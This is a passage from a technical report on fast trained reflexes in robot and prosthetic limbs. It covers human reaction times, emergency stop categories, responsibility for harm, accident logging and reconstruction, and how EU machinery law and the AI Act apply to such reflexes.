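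*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between stopping upright and falling with its joints damped. It tries to stop upright only if two trained estimators both predict success five times in a row. In simulation, this rule approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure and rejected about 10% of the stops that would have worked. On a real G1 robot, the researchers triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of five recorded movements, 30 times each. The robot failed in 5 of 90 attempts on the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 on the hardest. These figures are less reliable because the researchers had not recorded the robot's pose and inferred the failures from the estimators' output.

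A robot in mid-air has no safe stop. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap. A filter that only avoided danger rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also required it to reach the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall on landing. The most successful filter required the robot to cross, land and remain safe afterwards.

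Much of this difficulty comes from the legs, and a guard for an arm's processor often doesn't need to act on them. If a reflex in the hand goes wrong, the guard can cut the torque in that arm while the legs stay powered and keep the robot upright. This works when the hand is empty or holds something light. If both arms are carrying the 20 kg box from the earlier example, the guard has to warn the balance controller or lower the arms slowly.

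## Can a person stop or correct a reflex?

A person cannot stop a single reflex, because it is over before they notice it. The arm in the earlier collision example stops about 26 ms after contact, while people need about 200 ms to press a button that is already under their finger. They can, however, stop a limb that keeps responding wrongly. They have the most control before the reflex happens, when they set its limits and decide whether to switch it on.

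### How long people take to react

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults in nearly ideal conditions. Each person kept a finger on a button and pressed it whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, every one to two seconds. They took 231 ms on average, or 213 ms after subtracting equipment delays. Reactions to sound and touch are faster. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* cites typical values of 250 ms for sight, 170 ms for sound and 150 ms for touch, so a vibrating alarm could save a tenth of a second compared with a visual one. But even in 150 ms, a controller running at 1 kHz completes 150 cycles.

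People working with robots do not expect frequent faults, and they react more slowly when one occurs. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes an experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop button. Adding two standard deviations to allow for slower people gives 1.42 seconds.

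In a pilot experiment of their own, nine men watched an arm move back and forth and hit a stop button when it overran its target. They took about 400 ms when the arm moved at 15 cm per second and 250 ms at 45 cm per second, because a faster overrun is easier to see. At the standard reduced speed of 25 cm per second, these reaction times have the following consequences:

| Situation | Reaction time | Control cycles at 1 kHz | Distance the arm moves |
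|---|---|---|---|
| Expected signal, finger on the button | 213 ms | 213 | 5 cm |
| Arm overruns its target | 310 ms | 310 | 8 cm |
| Arm unexpectedly approaches | 530 ms | 530 | 13 cm |
| The same, for a slow responder | 1,420 ms | 1,420 | 36 cm |

Reaching for the button accounts for part of the delay. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed 12 men from lifting their fingers off a pad to pressing the stop button on a hand-held controller. This took 110 to 169 ms on average, depending on the button, and a large button on the front was the quickest to reach.

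People also have to decide whether something is wrong. Helander and colleagues point out that an operator under pressure to keep a production line moving may wait for stronger evidence before pressing the button. Needless withdrawals, which testers already struggle to recognise, make this decision harder.

People have more time to stop a series of wrong reflexes than a single one. If a worn sensor makes a hand jerk open five times a second, an operator who reacts in 0.53 seconds stops it after three jerks, and one who takes 1.42 seconds stops it after eight. If the hand was holding a pan of hot oil, the first jerk has already done the damage. If it was sorting cardboard boxes, eight jerks may do no harm. Some faults last much longer. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, which is a fault that someone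 with a stop button can end.

### What an emergency stop reaches

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, limits designers to stop categories 0 and 1. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes category 2 as a way to pause a robot while someone is in its work area, so it can resume quickly afterwards. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes the same division in a commercial robot. The robot's emergency stop always ends with the power off, while its protective stop can leave the power on.

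The stop category matters more when a limb has its own processor. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power and cannot carry out any commands the processor still issues. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep power while the robot slows down, so a reflex could interrupt the braking. *Emergency Stop Time & Distance*, a page from an industrial robot manual, gives maximum stopping times of 0.44 to 0.72 seconds at full speed, during which the arms travel 0.9 to 1.6 metres. A limb processor running at 1 kHz completes 440 to 720 cycles in that time.

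After a category 2 stop, a reflex could still move the limb. OSHA says the standstill is monitored and any movement triggers an immediate stop. A person who brushed against the robot's skin could therefore trigger a reflex, and the resulting movement would trigger the immediate stop. To avoid this, designers would have to switch the reflex off during the standstill, or leave the hand out of the monitoring and accept that it may move.

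All this assumes that the stop reaches the limb, which depends on the wiring. Robotiq explains that if its E-Pick vacuum gripper draws power from the robot's wrist, an emergency stop cuts that power and the gripper drops whatever it is holding. If the gripper is connected directly to the robot's controller or to a backup supply, it stays powered and keeps its grip. Opentrons' *Emergency Stop Pendant* describes a laboratory robot whose gripper motors stay on so that it does not drop its samples.

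Neither company describes these grippers as having reflexes, so keeping them powered only maintains their grip. A limb processor on the same supply could still open, close or jerk the hand after the operator pressed the button. The ISO standard requires an emergency stop to override all other functions and normally to cover the whole machine, though it allows exceptions where stopping everything would create new hazards. A sensible exception for a hand would keep the motor powered but block the processor's commands, leaving the grip at its last safe force. The standard also requires that a stop not impair the release of trapped people, so the hand would need a separate release control that works after the stop.

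The standard also says that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. Humanoids do not meet this ideal yet, because they can fall when they lose power. LimX Dynamics' *Oli EDU User Manual* (2026) tells operators to make sure that nobody is within 2 metres before they trigger the emergency stop. UBTECH's *Precautions*, for another humanoid, describes a remote button that freezes the joints and, if that fails, a button on the robot's back that cuts the power. Someone has to walk up to an out-of-control robot to press the second button. Pressing either robot's button without checking first is therefore risky, and checking makes the response slower than the reaction times above.

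### Control before, during and after

People can still control reflexes in several ways, but each depends on accurate information:

| When | What a person can do | What the robot has to show them |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Set the threshold | The value the limb is using now, in newtons or degrees |
| Before | Choose the permitted movements | How far, how fast and how hard each reflex can move the limb |
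| Before | Enable a reflex for one task | Whether it is on, and when that permission expires |
| During | Press stop | Which limbs have stopped, and which still have power |
| During | Let go of a hold-to-run control | Which limbs the control covers |
| During | Switch to a reduced mode | Confirmation that the lower limits also bind the reflexes |
| After | Review what happened | What the limb sensed, what it did and what the central controller had ordered |
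| After | Adjust the reflex | How the new setting would have changed past responses |
| After | Withdraw it | What protection the robot loses without it |

The display should show the settings that the limb reports back. If it shows the operator's last entry instead, a lost message could leave the limb set to 9 newtons while the screen shows 5. OSHA notes that some of a robot's safety settings are visible only on its display. It wants trained people to verify these settings and users to check periodically that they are still valid. A limb that adjusts its own threshold would need such checks more often.

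A hold-to-run control allows movement only while someone keeps it pressed. OSHA describes a related three-position switch for people who program a robot at close range. The robot moves only while they hold the switch in the middle position, so it stops if they let go in surprise or clench their hand. Their fingers are already on the switch, which saves the reaching time that Collins measured. The switch stops other equipment, including a limb processor with its own power supply, only if someone has connected it to that equipment.

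The reduced mode has a similar weakness. If the central controller enforces the 25 cm per second limit by planning slower movements, a reflex can bypass it, since the 4 kg arm can reach that speed within 5 ms. The motor drive or a guard therefore has to enforce the limit.

Current displays show little of this. The remote control for LimX Dynamics' humanoid shows whether the emergency stop is active, whether the motors have power and which faults the robot has detected, with a separate code for a power fault in each hand. It would not show an operator that a hand with no faults was about to act on its own.

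Reviewing every reflex takes too long if there are many. At ten seconds each, 1,000 corrections a day by one hand would take almost three hours to check. The robot could instead flag cases where the reflex conflicted with the central controller, came close to its limits or happened unusually often. A person can then adjust or withdraw the reflex before it fails again, though this can't prevent harm from the first failure.

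### When the limb is part of a person

The wearer of an artificial hand cannot step back from it, and pressing a stop button would occupy the other hand. But the wearer knows things that the hand cannot sense. For example, they might want to keep holding a painfully hot dish because a child is underneath it.

In *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) compared a warning alone with a warning plus a reflex. Participants used muscle signals to control a prosthetic hand fixed to a table. They wore eye masks and earmuffs while grasping a brass tube filled with water. Electrodes on their skin produced buzzing to indicate grip force, and tingling if the hand predicted that the tube was hotter than 60 °C.

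In the first test, two able-bodied people and two amputees opened the hand themselves when they felt the tingling. The median time from grasp to release was 1.93 seconds. In the second test, with four able-bodied people and two amputees, a simulated spiking neuron also opened the hand automatically while the participants tried to open it. The median fell to 1.39 seconds. Both times include 0.75 seconds for predicting the temperature, because the sensor takes about 6 seconds to settle.

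The reflex probably explains most of the improvement between the two tests, although they also differed in other ways. The second had more participants, and its only hot temperature was 65 °C, while the first used four between 62.5 and 80 °C. The reflex changed the hand's muscle commands as soon as the prediction was ready, 0.57 seconds earlier than the participants did on their own, and the hand let go 0.54 seconds earlier. It would also help when a wearer misses the warning, since participants recognised the tingling only 94.3% of the time.

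Xie and colleagues did not test whether a wearer could overrule the reflex, but their timings suggest that this would be very hard. In the second test, participants pressed a button to report the tingling 0.35 seconds after the prediction, when the hand was already opening. The hand had lost its grip after 0.62 seconds. If changing the muscle commands takes 0.57 seconds, as in the first test, a wearer who wanted to hold on would have about 0.05 seconds to spare.

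A heat reflex could allow more time than this. If the hand can tolerate the heat for another second, the reflex could warn the wearer first and open the hand only if they do nothing, or let them tense a muscle to keep their grip. This would give the wearer a veto and make false alarms less harmful, which matters because the temperature prediction was off by 8.3% on average, or about 5 degrees at the threshold. With a slipping glass or a trapped finger, there is no time for a warning, so the wearer has to choose the setting in advance.

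### The precedent of airbags and saw brakes

Drivers and carpenters have long trusted safety devices that act too fast for a person to approve or stop them. A frontal airbag inflates within about 50 ms of the start of a crash. The table-saw brake made by the US company SawStop runs a weak electrical signal through the blade and detects the change when skin touches it. It then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade in about 5 ms. A rule that machines may act only when a person can approve or stop them would prohibit both devices.

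Makers of airbags and saw brakes can test them directly. US airbag rules involve crashing cars into a rigid barrier at up to 56 km per hour with instrumented dummies inside. For saws, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a test in which a probe representing a finger approaches the spinning blade at 1 metre per second. The blade may cut no deeper than 3.5 mm, so the brake has about 3.5 ms to act.

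The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the victims were children or small adults sitting close to the airbag. In most cases the airbag had worked as designed, but early crash tests relied on dummies the size of an average man. NHTSA later added tests with dummies of children and a small woman. It also estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017, which is why the public accepted a redesign instead of a ban.

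Devices such as airbags and saw brakes perform one specified action in one kind of emergency, while a trained reflex may choose among many actions and work all day. The model network that dorsaVi evaluated has four possible outputs, including tightening the grip and releasing it, and choosing the wrong one of those two can be dangerous. Frequent use also means that even a low error rate produces regular mistakes. If a hand makes 500 reflexes a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, it makes a mistake every 20 days on average, whereas most airbags never inflate. A saw brake also ruins its cartridge when it fires, so the owner always knows that it has fired.

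A reflex that acts constantly can still be defensible. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply a car's brakes several times a second without the driver's approval. They follow rules that engineers wrote for one narrow purpose, and they can usually correct a mistake in the next cycle. A reflex that only loosens a robot hand's grip while it sorts empty cups is at least as easy to defend. Anti-lock brakes are a much weaker precedent for a trained network that can move an arm in any direction, because nobody has specified in advance what it should do in each case.

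### Who is responsible if nobody could intervene

Suppose a heat reflex opens a robot's hand, spilling hot oil that burns a passer-by. The operator was watching with a finger on the stop button, but the hand opened within 30 ms, too fast for the operator to react. Blaming the operator would be unfair, and philosophers disagree about who should be blamed instead.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. If a machine learns during use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do, and he thinks people are responsible only for what they can control. This argument fits a skin with on-chip learning fairly well, but it fits a frozen network less well because the maker chose to sell a fixed product and could have tested it more.

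*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to be able to intervene at the moment of action. The hand fails the first condition if it cannot take account of a person under the pan. It could still meet the second if an engineer had approved the heat reflex for carrying oil and knew the risk.

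In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) rejects the premise. On this view, holding someone responsible can mean asking them to explain themselves, make amends or change what they do, none of which requires that they controlled the event. The maker could therefore owe the burned person an explanation and a safer hand even if no engineer was at fault.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. A stop button that works too slowly makes this more likely, because the operator appears to be in charge. Manuals can add to the problem. LimX Dynamics makes users bear all risks of improper use, which could include pressing the emergency stop without first clearing the 2-metre area.

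It seems fairest to assign responsibility according to the choices people really had, whatever legal duties apply. The maker decided which movements the reflex could make and how thoroughly to test them. The company that installed the robot decided to let it carry hot oil near people, and somebody set the heat threshold. The operator is responsible if the hand had opened needlessly twice that week, the robot had clearly reported it, and the operator had the authority to switch the reflex off but left it on.

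## How can a failure be reconstructed afterwards?

When a robot spills a pan of oil, investigators need to know why its hand opened before they can decide who is responsible. No witness can explain a movement that took 30 ms, so investigators have to rely on the robot's records.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes investigating robot accidents with the same three questions used for air accidents: what happened, why it happened, and what would prevent it from happening again. The second question is the hardest to answer for a reflex.

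### Six possible causes

The fault could lie in the sensor, the network, the chip, the arbitration rule or the motor. It is also possible that every part worked and the reflex met its specification, but was wrong for a hand holding oil above a person. Investigators can separate these causes by following the signal through the limb and comparing records at each step:

| Comparison | If the two disagree, suspect |
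|---|---|
| The fingertip's temperature reading and an independent measurement | The sensor |
| The network's response to that reading in simulation and the response that the specification requires | The network |
| The simulated pulses and the real chip's pulses | The chip |
| The command that reached the motor drive and the one that the arbitration rule should have let through | The arbitration rule |
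| That command and the finger's actual movement | The motor |

If all five pairs agree, the reflex worked correctly and the failure came from the situation. If a record is missing, investigators cannot distinguish between two possible causes. For example, if the chip and the central controller both ordered the hand to hold on but it opened, the fault could be in either arbitration or the motor when there is no record of the command at the motor drive.

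Surgical robotics has a working example of an arbitration record. *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (2026) describes electronics that switch an electrosurgical generator, which delivers energy to tissue. The electronics label each change of output with its cause: a pedal, software, or a pedal taking over from software. They record a takeover even if the output stays the same. But they log only the command, which the generator does not always carry out. When the researchers held down a second pedal as well, only the first pedal's mode stayed active. Investigators would need a separate measurement to know what energy the patient received.

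### How much to record

The fullest record would include every neuron's voltage. For a network of 200 neurons, with 2 bytes per voltage and 10,000 samples a second, this takes

200 × 2 × 10,000 = 4,000,000 bytes per second

That is 4 MB a second, or 14.4 GB an hour, for one processor. A robot with 20 of them would fill a one-terabyte drive in about three and a half hours.

Recording only the pulses takes far less space. If each of 200 neurons fires 20 times a second on average (an invented figure), and each pulse needs 5 bytes for its time and the neuron's number, the record grows by 20 kB a second, or 72 MB an hour. However, it does not show how close a silent neuron came to firing.

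On a digital chip with frozen weights, investigators can recalculate the neurons' voltages from the raw sensor readings and a known starting state. Sixteen sensors read 1,000 times a second produce 32 kB a second, and saving all 200 voltages once a second adds only 400 bytes. On an analogue chip, noise makes the recalculation inexact, so the recorder should measure at least the release neuron's voltage directly, which adds 20 kB a second.

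A rolling memory is a sensible compromise. It overwrites its oldest data until a trigger saves the last few seconds. Even the full set of voltages needs only 40 MB for ten seconds. Alongside the sensor readings and pulses, the memory should hold the commands at each step, the motor's response, the chip's temperature, the network version and the thresholds in force at the time. It should also hold the central controller's orders and plan, which may show why the hand was carrying oil there. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar list for robots in general, and recommends recording near misses and unexpected stops as well as accidents.

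The saved data must survive a power cut, because an operator's first response may be to press the emergency stop. The recorder should also flag gaps in its data. The da Vinci module counts the lost events it detects, though its designers warn that this count can miss some losses.

### Triggers that miss the cause

Suppose a robot drops a pan from a height of 1 metre and saves the last 300 ms of data when its microphone picks up the crash. The pan takes about 450 ms to reach the floor, so the saved record starts about 150 ms after the hand let go. The hand is already open by then, so the record doesn't show why it opened.

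A longer memory would solve this problem, but only if the trigger fires. A recorder triggered by excessive force will miss a hand that lets go for no reason, because the force only falls. Power companies have the same problem with protective relays, devices that detect a fault on the grid and open a circuit breaker to isolate it. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), from the council that monitors grid reliability in western North America, explains that a relay may trip when there is no fault and leave no event record, because nothing triggered the recording. It advises companies to trigger recorders whenever a breaker operates.

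The equivalent for a hand is to save a record of every reflex. If there are 500 reflexes a day and each record holds two seconds of data at 100 kB a second, the records take up 100 MB a day.

A missed reflex needs a different trigger to start the recording, because the limb processor has issued no command. The guard's independent sensor could trigger it, for example when motor current stays above its limit for 10 ms and no release follows. Slow changes need a permanent log. A fingertip that has lost sensitivity over six months will look normal in any ten-second recording, but a series of self-test results would show the decline.

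### How a clock error reverses cause and effect

Suppose a robot is carrying a box in both hands. The right hand opens because of a faulty sensor, the load shifts, and the left hand opens 3 ms later. If the right hand's clock is 5 ms fast, the logs look like this:

| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Right hand opens | 0 ms | 5 ms |
| Left hand opens | 3 ms | 3 ms |

The left hand now seems to have opened first, and investigators may spend days testing a sensor that works.

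If the clocks in two limbs run at rates that differ by 20 parts per million (an assumed figure), they will drift 5 ms apart in 250 seconds. The limbs therefore need a regular time signal, and each should log the corrections it makes to its clock. If every clock stays within 0.1 ms of the true time, investigators can trust the order of two events only if their timestamps differ by more than 0.2 ms.

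Each limb also has to timestamp its own events. If the central controller timestamps messages as they arrive, a 5 ms delay on the data bus causes the same error as a clock that is off by 5 ms.

Power grid engineers can reconstruct a disturbance precisely from recorded voltages and currents and the synchronised times of breaker movements, according to NERC (2023), the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. But NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) describes a company that lost all ability to monitor and control its grid after it replaced a failed GPS clock and set up the time service incorrectly. A limb processor should therefore use synchronised time only to label its records, so that a wrong clock cannot stop or delay a reflex.

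### Running the failure again

If the chip is digital and the network is frozen, investigators can load the saved starting state, feed in the recorded signals and expect exactly the same pulses. If the pulses differ, either the record is incomplete or the chip has a fault. As with any recorded contact, the replay is valid only until the hand moves differently than it did in the recording.

Analogue chips may respond differently to the same signals each time because of noise. Because of device mismatch, another chip of the same model is a poor substitute, so investigators should keep the original. With on-chip learning, the network may have changed since the accident, and replaying the signals could change it again. Investigators would need the weights from the moment of failure and a way to switch learning off. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) makes the more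 general point that investigators may have only an approximation of the AI system that failed and need principled ways to express the resulting uncertainty.

Repeated runs can still give good evidence if only one factor changes. Suppose the chip was at 45 °C when the hand dropped the pan. Investigators replay the signals 200 times at that temperature and 200 times at 25 °C, in random order so that gradual wear does not affect one group more than the other. The processor orders a release in 60 of the hot runs and 4 of the cool ones (invented figures). A difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

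This shows that heat makes the failure more likely, but not that heat caused this accident. If heat sometimes causes a release and never prevents one, about 56 of the 60 hot releases would not have happened at 25 °C, and the odds that heat caused the accident would be about 14 to 1. The same method works for a different network version, supply voltage or order from the central controller. It can miss a fault that needs two unusual conditions at once, so investigators should start from the recorded conditions and change one at a time.

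If none of 200 runs reproduces the failure, the earlier zero-failure rule only shows that its probability is below about 1.5% per run. A hand that makes similar contacts hundreds of times a day could still fail that way regularly.

### How power grids investigate fast decisions

Protective relays are a useful model because they also act within milliseconds, before any operator could approve the action. NERC counts three kinds of misoperation: failing to operate, operating too slowly, and operating when not required. The same categories would suit failures of robot reflexes.

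Under NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, a company has 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether its protection equipment misoperated. Once it finds a cause, it has 60 days to either plan a correction and check whether its other equipment needs the same fix, or explain why no correction would help. That check would be especially valuable for robots, since thousands of robotic hands may run identical software.

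Grid companies also count all operations, so they can calculate a failure rate. NERC reports 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6%. In western North America the rate was 4.55% that year, and WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* puts it at 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025. These rates would be far too high for a busy robot hand. At 5.6%, a hand that makes 500 reflexes a day would get 28 wrong.

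Even the number of robot accidents is hard to find. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues cite a US count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, but the count does not measure how often robots operated without harm.

Fewer than half of power-grid relay misoperations with a known cause come from a broken relay. NERC attributes 43% of the 2024 cases to human performance, including 26% to incorrect settings. In the west, incorrect settings caused 88 misoperations and relay failures caused 30. Relays follow rules that engineers wrote, so trained networks may fail in other ways. Still, these figures suggest that a log of who set each threshold, and when, could be as useful for reconstructing a failure as a record of the neuron voltages.

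They also suggest that recorders help. WECC lists 12 misoperations that companies could not explain in 2024. Six involved electromechanical relays, which cannot record events, although WECC expects these to be only a small fraction of installed relays. Only two involved microprocessor relays. The unexplained share of all misoperations fell from 8.8% in 2020 to 5.6% in 2024.

### Flight recorders for robots

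*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. The recorder overwrites its oldest records, and data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording does not affect the robot's behaviour. The records have fields for each motor's demanded and actual positions, the robot's decision and the reason for it, and the times on the robot's clock and the recorder's.

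The draft suggests recording data on motors and nearby obstacles every two seconds. A 26 ms reflex would have about a 1.3% chance of coinciding with one of these records. The format also allows manufacturer-defined fields and records of irregular events, so a limb processor could add a detailed record whenever it acts.

A later experiment showed that a simple recorder can help investigators reconstruct an accident. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out two warehouse accidents involving a powered suit while a recorder logged 12 values once a second. Two investigators who did not know the script then interviewed the participants and examined the data.

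In the first accident, a worker fell during a scuffle with the person wearing the suit. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed him. But a fault had kept the muscle sensor readings out of the log, so the investigators had little confidence in this. In the second accident, the wearer dropped a box on himself. Every value in the log fell to zero when this happened, and the investigators correctly concluded that the suit had lost power. A faulty recorder could also have written zeros, but the wearer remembered that the suit had stopped responding, which supported their conclusion. The suit logged one record a second, which was enough here because the power stayed off, but it would not have captured a brief wrong reflex.

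Other proposals involve more recording. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging sensors and controller variables throughout a run, ideally without losing detail, so that engineers can step through it afterwards. *Embodied AI* (2025) proposes that standards require recorders that cover the minutes before an accident, but warns that they would give data thieves another target. Logs of forces and pulses reveal less than camera footage, but a prosthetic hand's log could still show a lot about its wearer's day.

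Researchers also disagree about what the records are for. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues point out that aviation keeps safety investigations separate from blame, which encourages people to speak openly. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for systems of several AI agents, would use the same certified record both to learn from an accident and to determine who contributed to it and how much. Robot makers might be less willing to record near misses if the records could count against them in court.

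### The humanoid that flailed in the air

Two similar incidents in 2025 involved the Unitree H1, a 1.8-metre humanoid. In May, an H1 hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory began to thrash. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that engineers switched it off before it hurt anyone. New Atlas speculated that the tether might have made the robot respond as if it were losing its balance.

A later incident has a clearer explanation. An H1 named DeREK, also hanging from a support, flailed so violently that it knocked over equipment and brought down the crane holding it, according to Dynamic Business. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* quotes the robot's handler, Cix Liv, as saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

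Nothing in these accounts suggests that a limb processor was involved. Liv's explanation points to a policy that controlled the whole body, so the incident is evidence about central control. Investigators could still approach it in the same way.

The explanation is plausible because a standing robot can tip its body back upright by pushing with a leg. In the air, the same push only swings the leg, so the error remains and the policy keeps commanding corrections. If this is what happened, the sensors, computer and motors may all have worked, and the cause was a policy running in a situation it could not handle.

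But Liv's statement is an operator's account, not the result of an investigation, and Fox News received no reply from Unitree before its deadline. Engineers could check the account against the robot's logs. A joint that moved against its command would point to a motor fault, and a tilt reading that changed while the body hung still would point to a sensor fault. Engineers could also run the policy repeatedly at low torque, sometimes with the feet on the ground and sometimes off it. If the robot flailed only with its feet off the ground, that would support Liv's account.

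Liv blamed human error and advised others not to repeat it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends looking beyond the last visible mistake. In this case, the software let someone start the policy while the robot was hanging. The software could instead refuse to start the policy until the feet register the robot's weight. This check should apply only at the start, because a jumping robot's feet also leave the ground, and cutting its balance control in mid-air would make it fall.

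## What do safety standards and laws require?

Testing, guards and recorders all cost money, so the law will partly determine how many robots get them. Suppose a company plans to sell a humanoid factory robot in the European Union. Its hands have two trained reflexes, each run by a network that does not change after training. The release reflex opens the hand when it has trapped someone's finger, and the slip reflex tightens the grip when an object starts to slide.

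### A safety function or a better grip?

The maker's duties depend heavily on what it intends each reflex to do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It explains that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Automation, convenience and better performance don't count as safety functions.

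The release reflex is therefore a safety function, while the slip reflex is not, as long as its only purpose is to avoid dropping parts. This gives makers a reason to describe a reflex as a performance feature, but the AI Act's new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, errors in any machine's control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine holds may fall. A slip reflex that drops a heavy part on a worker breaks both rules, even if the maker sold the reflex as a convenience.

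The rules can also conflict. For example, a hand that releases a trapped finger may drop its load. If the state of the art makes it impossible to meet a requirement fully, the Regulation obliges the maker to come as close as possible.

### Standards for the arms, the balance and the AI

Standards are voluntary, but following them makes it easier to show that a product is legal. If the EU has formally listed a standard as supporting a law, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

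For the robot's arms, the maker would start with ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, whose 2025 edition includes the contact force limits discussed earlier. For the reliability of the safety functions, it could use ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels, or IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Conventional safety engineering expects the maker to trace each requirement to the part that fulfils it. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that trained networks break this link. No single weight in a trained network makes the hand open above 5 newtons, whereas an engineer can point to the component that does this in a threshold circuit.

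No finished standard covers the robot's balance. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 deals with industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, however many legs and arms they have. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, several steps from publication. It excludes robots outside industrial workplaces. It also excludes loads that can create dangerous situations, such as molten metal or acid, and a pan of hot oil may well count as one.

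The main guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that offers advice but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, such as the trained release reflex, from an ordinary safety function around AI-controlled equipment, such as a guard that caps the grip force.

The report also explains why the ordinary kind is easier to approve. If science already describes how a function's inputs relate to its outputs, engineers can show that a model of that function meets safety requirements. Fairly simple physics relates motor current to grip force, but no formula describes the signals an artificial skin produces when it touches a trapped finger.

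TR 5469's planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can set requirements. The comment period for the committee draft of its third part, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC).

The maker can therefore choose to have ordinary circuits provide all the protection people need. The network then only improves performance, and the special duties for AI safety functions no longer apply to it. But a force cap would still leave a finger trapped, so the maker would have to show that the capped squeeze is harmless and that the person can open the hand with a separate release control.

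### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Robots placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

The new law requires a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, to check safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. If the robot's maker builds its own release reflex, the check covers only that system, not the whole robot. If the maker buys a reflex component that is already certified, it does not need a new certificate just to install it.

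The law does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly includes a processor with on-chip learning and excludes a fixed threshold circuit. The dispute is over whether it includes networks that were trained before sale and then frozen, such as the release reflex.

Both sides can cite the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the European Union law's purpose. Recital 55 exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen network. But the software must also be programmed only to execute certain automated functions, and nobody programmed the network's rule. Recital 54 bases the need for the outside check on characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity, both of which a frozen network has.

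Companies that carry out such checks favour the broad reading. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that trained networks count even if their weights no longer change. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a working definition that covers learning before or during use. Both would gain business from this reading, but the law firm Gowling WLG also concludes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that any machine learning used for safety functions needs a notified body. Locherer and colleagues regard the question as unresolved.

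The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", but the broad one fits the law's stated reasons better and makes more sense for safety. Freezing a network keeps its behaviour from changing but does not make that behaviour easier to verify.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four manufacturers' associations asked for a delay of at least 24 months, partly because the meaning was unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that these machines are high-risk for good reason. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission has published four draft chapters of its guide, but its editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety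 functions by October. The guide will not be legally binding. For now, a cautious maker would plan for assessment by a notified body.

### What a notified body could check

The law allows the notified body to examine a sample product, examine every unit, or audit the maker's quality system. Examining a sample suits a frozen network on a digital chip, because every copy should behave the same. Analogue chips differ from one another, so an audit that covers the calibration and final test of each unit seems more useful for them.

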